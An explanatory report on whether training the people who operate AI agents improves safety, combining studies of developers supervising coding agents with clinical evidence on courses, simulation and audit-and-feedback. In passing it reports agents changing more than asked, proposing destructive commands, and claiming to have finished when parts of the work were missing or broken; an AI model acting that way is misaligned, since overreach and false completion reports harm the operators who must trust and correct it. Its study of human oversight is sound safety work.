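# Does training the people who operate AI agents improve safety?

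## What do operators of AI agents do, and what should training change?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, with little human direction between steps. Its tools may let it search the web, edit files, send messages or run programs, so a mistake can do damage before anyone reads its output. The operator is the person who sets the agent's task, approves or watches its actions, checks its work or stops it. Oversight is the operator's work of noticing and responding when an agent goes wrong.

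Companies and regulators often respond to the risks of AI agents by training the people who operate them. This training ranges from a twenty-minute video to days of practice on faulty agents. Nobody has good direct evidence on whether it improves safety. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned agent operators to training or no training and then measured harm. The closest evidence comes from other fields, especially the continuing education of doctors and nurses. How well that evidence applies to agent operators depends on what they do.

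### One task, start to finish

The work of operating agents is easiest to see in software development, because many developers already hand whole tasks to agents. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on tasks from their own projects. One task was moving the back end of a blog to PostgreSQL, a database system.

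Before the agent starts work, the developer writes down what the result should be and what the agent must leave alone. One of the 19 usually wrote "the situation, the success criteria, and the cautions". With older automation, planning the work and instructing the machine were separate steps. A coding agent can act on the plan as written, so anything missing from the plan is also missing from its instructions. The developer also sets permissions. For the blog, it would be sensible to let the agent edit the code and a copy of the database but give it no access to the live one. People differ a lot in how much of this they do. Of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete, and another used the default settings and had hardly looked at the rest.

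Partway through a task, the agent stops and asks for permission to run a command, and the developer approves or rejects it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, treats this decision as a separate job from reading the code the agent writes, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code. The requests also keep coming, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

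Developers can watch the agent work between requests. Most of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely did, whereas 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents a year later reported watching the output and stepping in when needed. The samples and questions differ too much to call that a trend. Park and colleagues saw developers drift between monitoring and just waiting. While waiting, one planned the next job and another watched YouTube.

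When the agent reports that it has finished, the developer reads the changes, runs tests and tries out the blog. One developer described looking for "the gap between my intent and the result". Developers often can't see this gap earlier, because no plan includes everything its writer wanted.

Developers sometimes have to stop the agent. The most common reasons in the survey were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had asked for (51%). About a third of respondents had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Stopping an agent takes some skill. One interviewee found that redirecting the agent did not get it back on track, and that the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. If the agent had already moved half a database, the developer would also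 need to know what it had changed so far.

The last job is to report the fault so that the deployer (the organisation that puts the AI system to use) can prevent it from affecting other people. This job appears least in the research. Park and colleagues identified seven stages of supervision, none of which consists of telling anyone else in the organisation. The closest is an optional stage in which developers record lessons in files that guide the agent next time. Only 20% of the surveyed developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so many of the others would have little to attach to a report.

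A course could train operators for any of these jobs, but skill at one does not guarantee skill at another. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. "Better oversight" is therefore too vague a goal, and a course designer has to specify which of the operator's decisions the training should change.

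### From a course to less harm

For training to reduce harm, people have to attend it, learn from it, work differently afterwards and catch more faults as a result. Catching those faults then has to prevent damage.

Trainers have had a vocabulary for most of this since November 1959, when Donald Kirkpatrick began a series of four articles on judging training. As Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick (2009), in *The Kirkpatrick Four Levels*, recount, he used the words reaction, learning, behaviour and results, and other people later called them levels. They fit an operator's course like this:

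| Link in the chain | Kirkpatrick's level | What a deployer could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | None; reaction (level 1) comes just after it | Completion records; trainees' opinions of the course |
| Knowledge | Learning (level 2) | A test on which commands can destroy data |
| Changed behaviour at work | Behaviour (level 3) | How often the operator opens a command's details before approving it |
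| More faults caught | Results (level 4) | The share of faulty actions that the operator stops |
| Less harm | Results (level 4) | Lost data, leaks or outages per thousand tasks |

The completion records that many employers keep do not even reach level 1. The levels are only labels for kinds of evidence. *Analysing synthesis of evidence in a systematic review in health professions education* (Maudsley and Taylor, 2020) notes that people often read them as a causal sequence, with each level producing the next, and that critics have objected because nobody has proved this.

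*A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) pooled 111 correlations from 34 studies to test how closely the levels are related. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Trainees' reactions correlated at 0.08 with what they knew at the end of the course, and that knowledge correlated at 0.11 with how they later did the job. Squaring 0.11 gives about 0.01, so test scores accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in job performance. According to survey data that Alliger and colleagues cite, companies in the mid-1990s collected reactions for over 90% of courses but checked behaviour at work for about 10%.

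Those correlations compare trainees with one another, so a course that improved everybody by the same amount could work well and still show a correlation near zero. *Effectiveness of training in organizations* pooled average gains instead and found almost the same effect at every level, about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which counts in favour of training. But its figure for learning rests on 234 estimates and its figure for results on only 26, so these are largely different courses, and employers that measure results may run better ones. Among doctors, the effect does seem to shrink from knowledge to practice. A 2007 meta-analysis that *Effective in-service training design and delivery* summarises found a medium effect on knowledge and a small one on performance and patients. A deployer who wants to know whether training changes how operators behave would therefore need to observe their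 behaviour.

Knowing about risks may not make agent operators behave more safely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 73% of developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The answers are self-reported, and something else about these developers probably explains both the awareness and the lax review, rather than one causing the other. Still, a course that only recounted past incidents would give most of these developers an awareness they already had.

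Checking more does not guarantee that operators catch more faults, because an operator can open every file and still look in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that people often missed a coding agent's silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, but the code can pass and still contain a fault that the tests do not cover.

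The final step can fail too. An operator may notice a fault only after it has caused harm, such as when the agent has already emptied the live database. A company that trusts its newly trained staff may also give agents riskier work, and so lose some of the safety it gained.

### Kinds of training and ways to measure them

Didactic training teaches by lecture, video or text, such as a recorded talk on dangerous commands, and gives learners little practice. In interactive training, learners practise, discuss or solve cases, as in a workshop where developers look for the bad requests among twenty approval requests. Many courses mix the two. The distinction depends on what learners do, and *A hierarchy of effective teaching and learning to acquire competence*, a paper on teaching evidence-based medicine, counts a lecture with question time as didactic.

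Audit and feedback does not require a classroom. Someone measures what a person does at work and shows them how it compares with a standard or with their peers' results. An operator might learn that they opened 40% of the commands they approved last month, while the team average was 75%.

To test whether training works, researchers prefer a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets it. This avoids the problem with letting operators volunteer for a course, where the keen ones would sign up and make the course look more effective than it was. Trained people can also pass on what they learn to untrained colleagues, so researchers may run a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups, for instance ten clinics to the course and ten to none. Doctors in the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so 300 doctors in ten clinics provide less information than 300 unconnected doctors,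 and an analyst who ignores this will be too confident in the result.

Trials often report a risk difference, which is the percentage of one group that did the desired thing minus the percentage of the other group that did. If 60% of trained operators and 50% of untrained operators read a command before approving it, the risk difference is 10 percentage points.

That measure doesn't show whether operators can tell a bad command from a good one, and reading commands only helps oversight if they can. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong automated advice or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a developer might accept broken code because the agent reported success. To see whether training helps, a researcher needs both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of faulty agent actions or outputs that the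 operator catches, so an operator who stops 8 out of 10 faulty commands has a rate of 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound actions or outputs that the operator wrongly rejects or halts, so wrongly stopping 9 out of 90 gives a rate of 10%.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to this kind of work, and some invented figures show why both numbers are necessary. Say an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are faulty. Before training, an operator stops 5 of the faulty actions and 5% of the 990 sound ones, about 50. After a course full of horror stories the same operator stops 7 faulty actions and 15% of the sound ones, about 149. The detection rate has gone from 50% to 70%, which would look splendid in an annual report. But the theory has a standard measure of how well someone tells the two kinds apart:

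d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. In this example d′ falls from 1.64 to 1.56. The operator now says no more readily but is slightly worse at judging when to do so, making two more catches but also about a hundred more needless stops. That may be worthwhile where the agent handles hospital records, though an operator who deals with needless stops every day will be tempted to go back to clicking yes.

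### Why clinicians, and how far the comparison goes

Like agent operators, clinicians already have the basic skills, are short of time and are accountable for what happens. Researchers have also tested training for clinicians on a far larger scale than training for AI operators. Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops*, a 2021 review from an international network that pools medical evidence, includes 215 randomised trials with more than 28,000 health professionals. A separate Cochrane review of audit and feedback includes 292 randomised studies. These studies mainly measured practice at work, usually whether clinicians did what experts recommend. Some trials also measured effects on patients, which were smaller. The clinical trials are therefore directly relevant to whether operators will do what they were taught when they are busy, which is where operator training looks weak.

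They say much less about spotting a fault. Most clinical courses teach people to do their own work differently, but an operator has to judge work that something else has done. Mitchell and colleagues stress that the person who must decide whether to delay the result is also the one who wants it.

Agents also change within months. Park and colleagues limited their study of online discussions to three months because tools and practices were changing so fast. A doctor who learns to send diabetic patients for a yearly eye examination can use that knowledge for a long time, but lessons about one agent's quirks will probably be useless once that agent is replaced. A habit such as reading a command before approving it should last longer.

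Small faults are common. In a survey, 41% of developers said they often met agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Disastrous faults must be much rarer per action, since people would soon stop using an agent that wiped a database every week. Operators therefore get plenty of practice with minor faults but almost none with the most serious ones. Plausible-looking code also makes faults harder to catch, and 51% of developers found it difficult to spot problems in it.

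The most important difference is probably the lack of a written right answer. *Improving knowledge and changing behavior towards guideline based decisions in diabetes care*, a controlled study of training for physicians, could compare what doctors did with guidelines on referrals and laboratory tests. No guideline can settle whether an agent should have rewritten forty files to move a blog, because the answer depends on what the developer wanted. The Cochrane review of meetings found signs that courses work better for simple behaviours than for complex ones, which suggests that clinical averages overstate how much training would help with this part of an operator's job. They are a better guide for duties that can be written as simple rules, such as never giving an agent the password to the live database or reporting every fault on the day it happens.

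## How much do courses and workshops change what clinicians do?

Clinicians who take a course follow recommended practice about seven percentage points more often, on average, than colleagues who don't. This average comes from Louise Forsetlund and colleagues' 2021 Cochrane review of 215 trials, in which most participants were doctors. Results varied so much between courses that the average doesn't reliably predict the effect of any one course.

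For their main analysis, the reviewers used only trials that had measured practice before the course as well as after it, so that they could subtract any head start:

adjusted risk difference = (trained − untrained, after) − (trained − untrained, before)

Suppose trained doctors go from examining the feet of 50% of their diabetic patients to 60%, while untrained doctors go from 52% to 55%. The trained group ends 5 points ahead but started 2 points behind, so the adjusted difference is 7 points. When a trial measured an amount, such as prescriptions per doctor, rather than a yes or no, the reviewers calculated the percentage change relative to the untrained group's average.

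| What the trials measured | Comparisons | Mean gain | Median gain | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended practice, yes or no (points) | 65 | 6.79 | 4.00 | 0.29 to 13.00 |
| Recommended practice, amount (% change) | 28 | 44.36 | 20.00 | 6.00 to 65.00 |
| Patient outcomes, yes or no (points) | 15 | 3.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 4.00 |
| Patient outcomes, amount (% change) | 28 | 8.35 | 2.00 | −1.00 to 21.00 |

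In every row the mean is well above the median, the middle result when all are ranked by size. This usually means a few courses did far better than the rest. For example, if five courses improved patient outcomes by 0, 0, 0.1, 4 and 12.4 points, their mean would be 3.3 and their median 0.1, as in the third row. The best course would account for three quarters of the total gain.

A quarter of the comparisons found a gain in practice of 0.29 points or less, and another quarter found 13 points or more. Some of this spread is chance, because results from small trials vary even when every course has the same true effect. Still, an employer buys one course, and its effect may be far from the average of the 65. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is narrow (6.62 to 6.97), but it doesn't predict what the next course will achieve.

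The reviewers rated their certainty in these results as moderate because most trials had an unclear risk of bias, as three of them explain in a Norwegian nursing journal (Reinar, Forsetlund and Rose, 2021, *Etterutdanning kan bedre helsearbeidernes praksis og pasientenes helse*). They had expected the results to vary widely and did not mark the evidence down for it, although the 2009 edition of the Cochrane review did. "Moderate certainty" now means that courses probably help a little on average, which is a weaker assurance than a buyer might assume.

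The average may also be too high. In the 2021 analysis, trials with a high risk of bias tended to report larger effects, as did trials that ignored the grouping of clinicians within clinics. The 2009 reviewers saw a surplus of small trials with large effects and warned that trials with fewer than 100 professionals may overestimate what courses do. As trials accumulated, the median gain in practice fell from 6 points in 2009 to 4 in 2021, and the median gain for patients fell from 3.0 to 0.1, though the two editions selected trials slightly differently.

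However, most of the trials tested fairly thin courses. The 2009 reviewers classed 54 of their 81 trials as "non-intensive", which covers teaching such as a single lecture from an outside speaker. Only one was classed as intensive, meaning small interactive groups led by a senior colleague or someone from the local organisation, over at least five days or in more than ten sessions. We therefore can't infer from these averages that a week of hard practice would also produce a gain of a few points.

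### Lectures against workshops

Many trainers believe that workshops change behaviour and lectures don't. Much of the support for this goes back to a few reviews from around 2000. *Impact of formal continuing medical education* (1999) found 14 suitable trials, of which seven had enough data to pool. The overall effect was 0.34 of a standard deviation, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.97, so it could easily have been zero. Sessions with some interaction had an effect of 0.67, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.45, which only just excluded zero.

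The 2001 edition of the Cochrane review concluded more firmly that lectures alone "are unlikely to change professional practice". Of its seven comparisons of lectures with no teaching, six found no significant benefit, and the seventh found a benefit on one of four skin-cancer checks. Where the reviewers could calculate standardised effects, the effect was −0.02 for lectures and 0.84 for teaching with any interaction, but the figure for lectures came from only three comparisons.

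*A hierarchy of effective teaching and learning to acquire competence* later drew on the 2001 edition. The 2007 meta-analysis in *Effective in-service training design and delivery* also reported larger effects for interactive teaching, especially in small groups from one discipline.

Almost all of this evidence compares lectures in some trials with workshops in others, and those trials may differ in much more than format. One of the most successful workshops in the 2001 edition aimed to cut the use of injections in routine care. Its organisers had established that patients' expectations were the obstacle, so they brought patients and health workers together in small groups to discuss them. Injections fell by more than 30% relative to the comparison group. The cause may have been the discussion, or it may have been that the organisers had identified the obstacle beforehand. The only trial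 in that edition to compare small groups directly with lectures found no difference between them.

By 2009 there were more than twice as many trials, and the pattern had changed. The median gain was 13.6 points for courses that mixed lectures and interaction, 6.9 for lectures and 3.0 for purely interactive courses. The Cochrane reviewers distrusted their own categories, because many trial reports barely described the teaching and they had put doubtful cases under "mixed". They suggested merging the mixed and interactive courses in future, which would have ranked courses with interaction above lectures again. In the one usable head-to-head trial, which taught prescribers to treat acute diarrhoea, the interactive version did 1.4 points better, a difference that chance could explain.

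The 2021 edition includes four head-to-head trials. Three of them, involving 370 professionals in total, used yes-or-no measures of practice, and the fourth measured amounts. The reviewers rated this evidence as very low certainty. Their exploratory analysis across all the trials in the review tended to favour lectures.

Neither finding settles the dispute. A very low rating is not evidence that the formats work equally well. If a whole course adds about seven points, the difference between two formats might be two or three, which would be hard to detect with a handful of trials. The exploratory analysis tested 22 possible explanations one at a time, so even if none of them mattered, about one would look important at the usual 5% threshold.

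Organisers also choose a format to suit the subject. If they use workshops for difficult skills and lectures for simple reminders, lectures will seem to work better even when they don't, because simple behaviour is easier to change. The same analysis linked skills training to worse compliance, more plausibly because the training covered harder subjects than because practising a skill makes people worse at it.

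The clinical trials therefore give an employer no good reason to reject a recorded talk, or to pay extra for a workshop just because it is a workshop. Forsetlund and colleagues asked for more trials that compare kinds of teaching. They plan no further updates on the comparison between courses and no courses, because more such trials are unlikely to change the answer. Their search ended in November 2016. The Cochrane group behind the review is no longer active after changes in British research funding, according to a notice on Cochrane's *Educational meetings and workshops for healthcare professionals* (2021).

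### Which duties a course can shift

The same exploratory analysis suggests which kinds of behaviour training changes most. These results have the weakness just described, because they compare different trials, but several are directly relevant to operators' work.

The 2009 edition of the Cochrane review reports a median change of −0.3 points for highly complex behaviours, 10.5 for moderately complex ones and 4.7 for simple ones. The reviewers judged complexity by how many things a clinician had to do, how much judgement they needed and whether the organisation had to change too. By that standard, opening a command before approving it is simple, and deciding whether an agent has understood the task is highly complex. Moderately complex behaviours improved most, so the effect doesn't fall steadily as complexity rises, but the result for highly complex behaviours is discouraging for anyone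 who hopes to teach good judgement in a short workshop.

In the 2021 analysis, courses meant to increase a behavior also appeared to work better than courses meant to reduce one. A course for operators could therefore teach "read the command" instead of "stop approving out of habit". Rewording may not achieve much, though, because operators would still face a queue of requests, just as doctors told to prescribe fewer antibiotics still see patients who want them.

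Clinicians who started from poor performance appeared to gain more. This is partly arithmetic, since a group that already does the right thing 95% of the time can improve by only 5 percentage points. Many of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey often approved actions without close review, so they would have plenty of room to improve. However, the 2009 edition found no link between starting performance and improvement, so it is less certain that poor performers gain more.

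In both editions, the gain varied with how serious the outcome was. In 2009 the median gain was 2.9 points for outcomes that the reviewers considered minor, such as the total number of tests a doctor ordered, 9.8 for moderately serious outcomes and 7.1 for the most serious. Training could therefore do less for people who oversee agents. Wiping a database is serious, but nearly every request an operator sees is harmless, so each approval probably feels minor, like ordering a blood test.

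The effect of a course on a workplace also depends on attendance. If a course improves the practice of those who attend by 10 points but half the staff stay away, the workplace improves by 5. Only 44 of the 81 trials in the 2009 edition had at least 80% attendance. The reviewers add that clinicians may choose courses on subjects that interest them and that they already handle well, so those who stay away could be the people with the most to gain. This is a reason to make operator training compulsory, as long as attendance isn't treated as evidence that the training worked.

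Effects also looked larger in trials with a short follow-up. This may be because skills fade, or because those trials taught easier things. In the 2009 edition, the median follow-up was six months, and one trial's follow-up ended after 14 days.

### Leaflets, visits and simulators

An employer could send people a document, which is cheaper than a course. Giguère, Zomahoun and colleagues concluded in *Printed educational materials* that printed material on its own may slightly improve both practice and patients' health. The review included 84 studies, according to a short NHS notice also titled *Printed educational materials*. Half of the randomised trials were at risk of selection bias, so the case for printed material is weaker than the case for courses. But most courses include printed material too, and the 2009 Cochrane reviewers counted it as part of the course. Some of the benefit attributed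 to teaching may therefore come from the printed material.

Educational outreach costs more. A trained person visits clinicians where they work and talks through one or two changes, much as a drug company's representative would. SUPPORT Summaries covers 69 studies with more than 15,000 health professionals. The median gain was 5 points, and the middle half of results ran from 3.0 to 6.2, whereas the 2009 range for courses alone was 2.9 to 15.3. Outreach is no more effective than a course on average, but its results are more predictable, mainly for prescribing. O'Brien, Rogers and colleagues (2007) found in *Educational outreach visits* that effects on other kinds of practice varied from small to modest, and they could not explain why.

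Direct comparisons between courses and other measures are scarce here as well. The 2009 edition of the Cochrane review has two, and courses did worse in both. In one, doctors who received outreach visits about anti-inflammatory drugs did 1.4 points better than doctors who attended a course. In the other, a course on the early detection of cancer did 8 points worse than sending someone to help practices set up an office system for it. In the 2021 edition, however, courses beat other measures, such as text messages, fees and office systems, by a mean of 9.99 points across six studies. The reviewers rated that evidence as low certainty, which makes it too weak a basis for concluding that teaching people works better than changing the system around them.

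Simulation produces by far the largest measured effects. *Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results* (McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues, 2011) pooled 14 studies with 633 learners. Deliberate practice means repeating a well-defined task at the right level of difficulty, with measurement and feedback after each attempt, often until the learner reaches a set standard. For example, trainee surgeons practised keyhole-surgery stitching on a video trainer until they reached proficiency 12 times.

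The pooled effect was a correlation of 0.71 between the type of training and skill. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula turns a correlation r into a gap in standard deviations:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.71, this gives about 2.0. For comparison, the average course raises how often clinicians do the right thing by 6.8 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56.8% is about 0.17 on the same scale if the percentages are converted with the z function from signal detection.

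That comparison is biased in favour of simulation, because most of the 14 studies tested skill on a simulator or in another exercise, while the Cochrane trials measured practice at work, often months later. Only six of the 14 were randomised, with between 13 and 38 learners each, and four compared learners only with their own earlier scores. Walsh (2014), in *Comment on "Simulation-Based Mastery Learning with Deliberate Practice"*, points out that in one trial the group that did better had also had more teaching, because it had deliberate practice on top of the ordinary curriculum while the other group had the curriculum alone.

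*Technology-enhanced simulation for health professions education* (2011) gives a better idea of how much training carries over to patient care. Across 609 studies that compared simulation with no training, the effect was 1.20 standard deviations on knowledge, about 0.8 on behaviour with patients and 0.50 on patient outcomes. Two thirds of those studies only compared trainees before and after training, which tends to exaggerate the effect. Even allowing for considerable exaggeration, the result for behaviour suggests that repeated practice with feedback can do more than the average course.

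Whether deliberate practice could help operators depends on what they practise. McGaghie and colleagues' studies covered procedures such as inserting a catheter, resuscitating a patient and recognising heart sounds. McGaghie and colleagues point out that the studies did not cover judgement under pressure, situation awareness or teamwork, and that nobody knew whether deliberate practice suits those skills. Stopping an agent and working out what it has already changed is a procedure that operators could rehearse. Noticing that something is wrong in a plausible plan is closer to the skills the studies left out. However, trainees did learn to recognise heart murmurs, which also involves picking out a fault from a normal background.

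### Surgical teams in Veterans Affairs hospitals

The best-known evidence that training staff can save lives comes from US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) covers 182,409 operations at 108 of them. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% in a year at the 74 hospitals that had gone through a team training programme, compared with 7% at the 34 that had not yet started.

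The programme drew on airline crew training. After two months of preparation, each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another about risks and to use a checklist to guide briefings before each operation and debriefings afterwards. Trainers then coached each hospital by telephone every quarter for a year.

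This resembles oversight more than most clinical training does. A briefing lets a team find a fault before anyone acts on it, and teams reported discovering at the last moment that a patient was taking blood thinners, or that an implant of the right size was not in the room. The researchers also found that mortality fell by a further 0.5 deaths per 1,000 operations for each extra quarter a hospital spent in the programme. We would expect this pattern if the training caused the decline.

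But the administration did not assign hospitals at random. It asked regional directors to rank time slots by how ready their hospitals were, and a hospital that is ready for training may already be improving. The trained hospitals also started with a higher death rate. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, their rate fell from 17 deaths per 1,000 operations to 14, while the rate at the other hospitals fell from 15 to 14. So the trained hospitals caught up with the others but did not overtake them, and hospitals that have had a bad year often do better the next year anyway. The 18% and 7% reflect a difference in improvement of two deaths per 1,000 operations.

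Neily and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing hospitals with similar starting mortality, size and complexity. The decline was then about 50% greater in the trained group (confidence interval 10% to 107%), whereas in the raw figures it was two and a half times as large. That is still a worthwhile effect, but matching cannot remove unmeasured differences such as a hospital's enthusiasm. Another problem is that the before-and-after comparison ran from 2007 to 2008 for 32 of the trained hospitals, but from 2006 to 2007 for the untrained group.

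A later cluster-randomised trial of team training, covered in the systematic review *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, did not confirm the result. Mortality fell in both groups of hospitals, with no significant difference between them. The review attributes the null result to flawed methods, including inadequate blinding of staff and assessors. Inadequate blinding is an odd explanation, since people who know they have been trained more often make the training look better than it is. However, the trial's estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as the one in the Veterans Affairs hospitals. Its ratio of odds ratios, where a value below 1 favours training, was 0.81, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.72.

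Even if the programme did save lives, the day of teaching was only part of it. In *Lesson from the VA's Team Training Program*, Neily, Mills and colleagues (2011) say they worried that hospitals would train everyone and return to "business as usual" the next day, so they made the briefings compulsory and kept telephoning the hospitals. They found that support from a hospital's leaders was the best predictor of whether briefings took place. In Britain, *Safer Delivery of Surgical Services* found that team training produced major improvements in both technical performance and teamwork only when hospitals also redesigned how the work was done. Its studies were too small to show any benefit to patients. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent would be a rule that two people discuss an agent's plan before the agent acts on a live database, along with a day's training in how to do that and a manager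 who checks months later that they still do it.

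## When does feedback on their own performance change what clinicians do?

Giving clinicians feedback on their own work improves their performance by about six percentage points on average, roughly as much as a course does. It seems to help most when clinicians start from a low level of performance and learn exactly what to change. Some of the gain usually disappears once the feedback stops.

Audit and feedback is a cycle. A clinic first picks a behaviour it wants to change, such as prescribing antibiotics for colds, which are viral and so don't respond to them. It counts from its records how often each doctor prescribed antibiotics to adults with colds in the past month. It then compares each doctor's rate with a standard, such as the rate of its most careful prescribers, and sends the doctor the result. The doctor and a colleague agree on something to do differently, perhaps recommending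 a painkiller and a follow-up call. A month later the clinic counts again.

According to Ivers and Foy (2025) in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, the method assumes that someone can measure the relevant part of the work quickly and accurately, and that professionals who see a gap between what they do and what they should do will try to close it. Ivers and Foy also distinguish feedback, which shows people a pattern in their past work, from a prompt, which appears while they are making a decision. A warning that appears when an operator is about to approve a deletion is a prompt.

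### What the trials found

The largest summary is Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a review of 292 trials by Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues (2025). The reviewers used 177 of these trials to compare feedback with no feedback on 558 yes-or-no measures of practice. The median gain was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of results ran from 0.0 to 8.6, so practice stayed the same or got worse on about a quarter of the measures. When the reviewers gave larger trials more weight, the mean gain was 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.1 to 8.2. They rated their certainty in that mean as moderate, and 39% of the trials had a high risk of bias.

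These figures are close to those for courses, but 56% of the groups in the feedback trials also received some form of teaching, and 15% received reminders. Programmes that added more of these had larger effects, so feedback alone probably achieves less than 6.2 points. Ivers and Foy expect adding teaching to help most where clinicians don't know how to act on their results.

More trials have not changed the estimated effect much. When researchers combined the earlier trials in order of date, the average had settled by 2003, after only 30 trials. Ivers and Foy say effects have grown slightly over the past decade, yet the median in the 2012 edition of the Cochrane review was 4.3 points, higher than the latest figure. The medians may not be comparable, because the 2025 reviewers counted every practice that a trial tried to change, including minor ones. Researchers in the field now mostly ask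 which kinds of feedback work better.

### Features of the more successful programmes

The Cochrane reviewers found that feedback had larger effects when clinicians saw their own figures instead of their team's, and when the comparison was with top performers or a benchmark. Comparison with the average of all peers made no significant difference. Effects were also larger when a respected local colleague the clinicians already knew was involved, when they could discuss the results as well as read them, and when they received a plan with specific advice.

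Most of this comes from comparing one trial with another, the same weak method that left the argument over lectures and workshops unsettled. A hospital that finds a respected colleague to present the figures may also be better run in other ways. Only two features have direct support from trials that compared two kinds of feedback: comparing clinicians with their peers at all, and helping them pick out the cases that matter most.

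Gains were also larger where starting performance was low and, as with courses, part of this is arithmetic. In the reviewers' pooled estimate, feedback multiplied the odds of doing the right thing by 1.47 (the odds ratio). A doctor who does the right thing 50% of the time would improve to 59.5%, a gain of 9.5 points. A doctor who starts at 90% would improve to 93%, a gain of 3 points.

Colonoscopy resembles oversight in that the doctor is searching for something most patients don't have. *The Effect of Midyear Report Cards on Colonoscopy Quality Measures* found no improvement among doctors who already met the national benchmarks. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 26.6% in 2011 to 33.5% in 2015, but chance could explain the trend. At a Veterans Affairs hospital that sent out report cards every quarter, the share rose from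 44.7% to 53.9%. That hospital started from a higher level, so room for improvement can't fully explain why the results differed. Neither result comes from a randomised trial.

Feedback also works better on things that the recipient controls. Ivers and Foy describe a trial at 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, in which a package of quarterly feedback, visits and computer support cut high-risk prescribing from 7.2% to 5.2%. It did not improve diabetes control, which depends on patients as well as doctors. Similarly, an operator decides whether to read a command but not whether the agent proposes a bad one.

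### Antibiotics in Boston and Los Angeles

Doctors often prescribe unnecessary antibiotics even though they know the guidelines. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the protocol for a trial published in 2016 by Meeker and colleagues, points out that most earlier programmes had assumed doctors didn't know the guidelines. Another course may achieve little for doctors who already know them. Employers face much the same problem with developers who have heard about incidents with agents and still approve actions without reading them.

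The trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices, all of whom were taught the guidelines. It then randomly assigned practices to three further measures, separately for each measure, so a practice could get none, some or all of them. In the first, the electronic record suggested alternatives to antibiotics. The second prompted clinicians to write down a justification for prescribing an antibiotic. The third, peer comparison, was a monthly email that compared each clinician's rate of unnecessary prescribing with the rates of the lowest prescribers.

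After 18 months, unnecessary prescribing had fallen in every group, including the control group. It fell significantly further with peer-comparison emails and with written justifications, but not with suggested alternatives. Because every group had received the teaching, the extra fall shows what the emails and justifications added to it.

The control group was essential. In the pilot for this trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, unnecessary prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year, but none of the three interventions was significantly associated with the drop. A clinic that had sent the emails and compared only the two years would have credited the emails with the improvement. An employer that starts sending feedback to all its operators on the same day could easily make the same mistake.

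The researchers then stopped all three measures and watched for another 12 months. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, from an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, gives the rates of unnecessary prescribing:

| Group | Start of the follow-up year | End of the year | Gap below control, start | Gap below control, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
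| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | – | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |

Only the peer comparison group was still significantly better than the control group at the end. Its advantage shrank by 3.9 points, but 2.4 of those points came from continued improvement in the control practices. The researchers suggest that doctors quickly noticed when the on-screen prompts disappeared, whereas peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of their professional self-image. However, the practices had volunteered, and a year is a short follow-up.

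Gains have lasted less well in other studies. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers 29 practices that had a teaching session and peer comparison. Doctors prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits for respiratory illness before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback ended, so about half of the gain was lost. The study had no control group, and some of those prescriptions were correct. In an earlier feedback study that Meeker's group mentions, prescribing returned to its original level.

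These relapses seem at odds with one of the Cochrane results, that repeated feedback went with smaller effects than one-off feedback. Theory also predicts the opposite, since a single email is easier to ignore than a monthly one that shows the same gap. Perhaps organisers repeat feedback when the problem is stubborn, or recipients stop opening the emails, and the data fit either explanation. In the antibiotic studies, clinicians usually lost some of their improvement when feedback stopped, which seems a better guide for an employer than a comparison between unrelated trials.

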